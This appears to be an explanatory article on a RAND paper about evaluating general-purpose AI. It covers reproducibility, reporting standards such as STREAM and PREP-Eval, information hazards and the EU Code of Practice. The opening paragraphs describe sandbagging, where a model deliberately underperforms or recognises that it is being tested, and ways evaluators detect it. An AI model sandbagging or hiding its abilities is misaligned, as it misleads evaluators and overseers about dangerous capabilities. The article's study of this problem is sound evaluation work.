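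More items, repeated runs and paired comparisons do not solve this problem, because they only make the score more precise. In RAND's terms, the problem is poor external validity. Reuel and colleagues' checklist includes checks for sandbagging and for signs that a model knows it is being tested. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, recommends benchmarks that keep changing, partly to prevent sandbagging. New questions protect well against memorisation, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. Items that closely resemble ordinary requests seem more promising.

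The problem is less severe when a model scores high on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a virus. A model can give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, but it needs the knowledge to score high, so a high score on a sound, uncontaminated test is still a warning. A low score is weaker evidence, and a company that wants to rely on it should show that strong elicitation, including fine-tuning, failed to raise it.

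## Documentation and the paper's reception

Documentation is the last of the RAND paper's four stages, but evaluators have to start on it earlier because they can only report what they recorded. McCaslin and colleagues list the paper's reporting measures: pre-registering the analysis, specifying the prompting techniques and compute budget, and giving baseline scores for comparison. They also cite it for the narrower points that example questions mislead readers if they are not typical of the test, that a test with few questions may lack statistical power, and that errors in the answer key can distort a score.

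### Repeating a test on a closed model

Testers reach a closed model through a company's servers. The company can change the model without changing its name, add hidden instructions or filters, and eventually retire it. Outsiders who want to check an old result therefore need the exact prompts, the dated version of the model, the logs of its replies, and the settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) and the maximum length of a reply.

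Suppose one laboratory reports 62% on a benchmark and another reports 71% for what seems to be the same model. If both kept their prompts and settings, either could rerun the other's test and might discover that the second laboratory had allowed longer answers. Nobody can rerun the tests once the developer retires that version of the model, but a third party with the logs could still regrade the old answers and find out whether one laboratory had graded more generously.

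David Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that good records do not guarantee identical results. A retest succeeds if its result falls within the original margin of error, so the first team has to report that margin.

Few published results include enough detail for a rerun. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings they consider the minimum for a rerun, usually the temperature or the maximum length. They also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. In these cases, the developers reported none of the basic settings, while the outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

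These figures may exaggerate the problem because they cover only what reached the team's database, which draws partly on leaderboards. A developer could have stated the temperature in an appendix that the software never read. Still, the database shows that a score can be hard to interpret without details of how the test was run. It lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two testers may have tested different models.

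### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing a benchmark question about making a virus more dangerous, along with its correct answer, could teach readers some of the knowledge the test is meant to guard against. Attackers could use even a high score to decide which model to try. McCaslin and colleagues call these information hazards and attention hazards.

Paskov et al. suggest that a company leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Their standard does not penalize a company that does this. They also show how to redact a test question, using an invented example about modifying a pathogen. The redacted version hides the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but still shows that the question asks for a step-by-step protocol and is about average in difficulty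 for the test.

Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the independent body instead of the company. That's an improvement if the body has biologists, enough time and the freedom to write something unflattering. It helps less if the body sees only what the company chooses to show it. The company also decides, at least at first, which details are too dangerous to publish.

However, the danger of disclosure can excuse only a small part of what goes unreported. Publishing the temperature setting, the number of questions or the margin of error would not help anyone make a weapon. The settings most often missing from Reuel and colleagues' database are similarly harmless.

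### STREAM

*STREAM*, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the clearest example of other researchers using the RAND paper. It sets out what companies should state about chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, the documents they publish about their new models. McCaslin and colleagues borrow RAND's definition of a human uplift study and call the RAND paper a checklist, but conclude that neither RAND's advice nor any other existing proposal covers the whole process in a form that companies can easily use in model reports.

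The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. Some apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat that the test concerns, which scores would be alarming or reassuring, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, where the answer key came from, who or what graded the replies, and how well graders agreed |
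| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why the test has no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have overturned it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

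A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. One of the team's invented examples shows what the criteria add. A company declares in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more tests. Readers can compare the result with that commitment, but they would have had nothing to check if the company had merely announced that the model was safe.

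McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 outside experts. They also had five people use a nearly finished version to grade two real model reports, to see whether the graders reached similar scores. They then clarified the wording.

The standard measures how well a report documents an evaluation, and readers must judge the quality of the evaluation themselves. A company could write 20 questions, have one junior employee produce the answer key with nobody checking it, and still earn full marks for that part of the report by disclosing all this. A careful laboratory that wrote a vague report would score poorly. Only information in the report counts, so a company that relies on human scores from a benchmark's original paper must repeat them to get credit.

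McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. RAND's suggestions concern how to run the test, so a reader who learns from the report that the test had 20 questions and an unchecked answer key can use them to object to both.

Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation, a practice they call "safetywashing". Their system therefore shows what is missing but assigns no pass mark or letter grades. *STREAM* awards points, which makes reports easier to compare but also lets a company quote a high total in a press release.

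### Other citations and comment

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues rated the RAND paper and six other frameworks, and based their own reporting framework partly on these seven. Their framework has five parts: design, preparation before the test, execution, upkeep of the evaluation, and reporting. This is close to RAND's four stages, with one added for upkeep. Of the seven, they rated only those from RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute as clearly covering the publication of results.

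Carro, Burnell and colleagues make the most specific criticism in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations. They note that RAND recommends pre-registration as a gold standard, but object that RAND and others give few details on how to do it. The criticism is fair, because a team that has never pre-registered a study may not know what to write or where to send it.

*PREP-Eval* sets out a protocol with six phases. In the first three, evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a project plan, which they deposit in a time-stamped repository. They then collect data, analyse it and file a final report that explains any departures from the plan. The plan can stay private or go only to a review board, which suits tests on dangerous subjects. Reviewers who can ask for changes also make it harder to cheat by running the test first and "pre-registering" it afterwards.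 *PREP-Eval* partly continues Paskov's own work, as she is one of its ten authors.

Pre-registration seems to be rare in practice. Reuel and colleagues' database had no link to a pre-registered plan for any of its 635 benchmarks. But the field for such links is part of their own new system, so the lack of links probably reflects its newness as well as evaluators' habits.

Manheim mentions "RAND's preliminary GPAI checklist" in one sentence, which lists it with *BetterBench* and *STREAM* as things to use until the International Organization for Standardization finishes its standard for evaluating language models. Manheim does not discuss what the RAND paper recommends.

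The best-practice document that NAAIMES published in July 2026 refers readers with questions about AI agents to four works, by NIST, METR and two research teams. RAND's paper is not among them, which is unsurprising because its specialised advice is about uplift studies and benchmarks.

Attention to the paper has been mostly scholarly, and much of it comes from a small group of researchers. Reuel co-wrote both *PREP-Eval* and *Evaluation Cards*, and Manheim also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*. *STREAM* is better evidence of wider interest, since none of its eight authors wrote the RAND paper. Companies may also use the suggestions without citing them, which wouldn't appear in a citation count.

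### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 10 July, ten weeks after RAND's suggestions. Companies that choose to sign it commit to documenting their models and keeping the documentation current. The Code's safety and security chapter adds documentation duties for models with systemic risk. According to Carro and colleagues, signatories must also run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk, and use independent sources of information when designing them.

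The RAND paper and the Code both call for evaluators to test carefully and keep records, but only the Code is tied to a legal duty. A signatory that neglects its commitments can no longer use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55.

Much of the paper's advice on documentation is meant to let other researchers check a result. The AI Act requires providers to give their technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but not to publish it. This eases the conflict over hazardous details, because officials can read them without making them public, but it does little to help an outside scientist repeat the test.

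Similar wording in the Code and the RAND paper does not show that one influenced the other. Paskov and colleagues had already used RAND's three criteria in their taskforce proposal, and Carro and colleagues describe broad agreement that evaluations should have these qualities, so the Code's drafters could have found them in many places. Two of Paskov's co-authors on *PREP-Eval* work at the AI Office, but that collaboration does not show that the Office adopted RAND's advice.

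Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers of GPAI models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An official deciding whether an evaluation was "state of the art" could use RAND's list to look for weaknesses, but a company does not break the law merely by skipping a suggestion.

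### The objection from cost

An evaluator who followed all of the paper's advice could spend a lot of money on a model that poses little risk. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists demand a lot of attention and lead teams to duplicate each other's work, and that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Carro and colleagues point to CRISP-DM, a data mining guide from the late 1990s that has outlasted more complex alternatives, and attribute its success to simplicity, pragmatism and proportionality.

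Proportionality here means matching the effort to the stakes. A start-up that adds an existing model to its customer-service software should not need a laboratory trial with hundreds of participants. Manheim usefully points out that information has no value if it does not change what anyone does. Another thousand test questions are a waste if the start-up would release its product whatever the score. Even a trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, may be worth the money if its result could stop the release of a model that helps people make weapons.

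The suggestions are optional, which answers part of this objection. Evaluators can skip any item that takes more resources than it is worth, and a small team can start with the least demanding ones. Manheim would encourage that, on the grounds that even a poor evaluation gives some information if its readers understand what the evaluators did. But the developer of a dangerous model can also skip the most demanding items. To prevent that, someone has to decide which tests are needed for which risks and require them.

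The objection is weakest against record-keeping. Software can save the prompts, settings, version and replies during a test with almost no effort, but reconstructing them a year later may be impossible. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for *STREAM*, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Reuel and colleagues try to remove even that work by having software assemble most of each card from existing sources. But the software can only collect what someone has recorded, and the median benchmark in their database had 10.7% of the information they were looking for.
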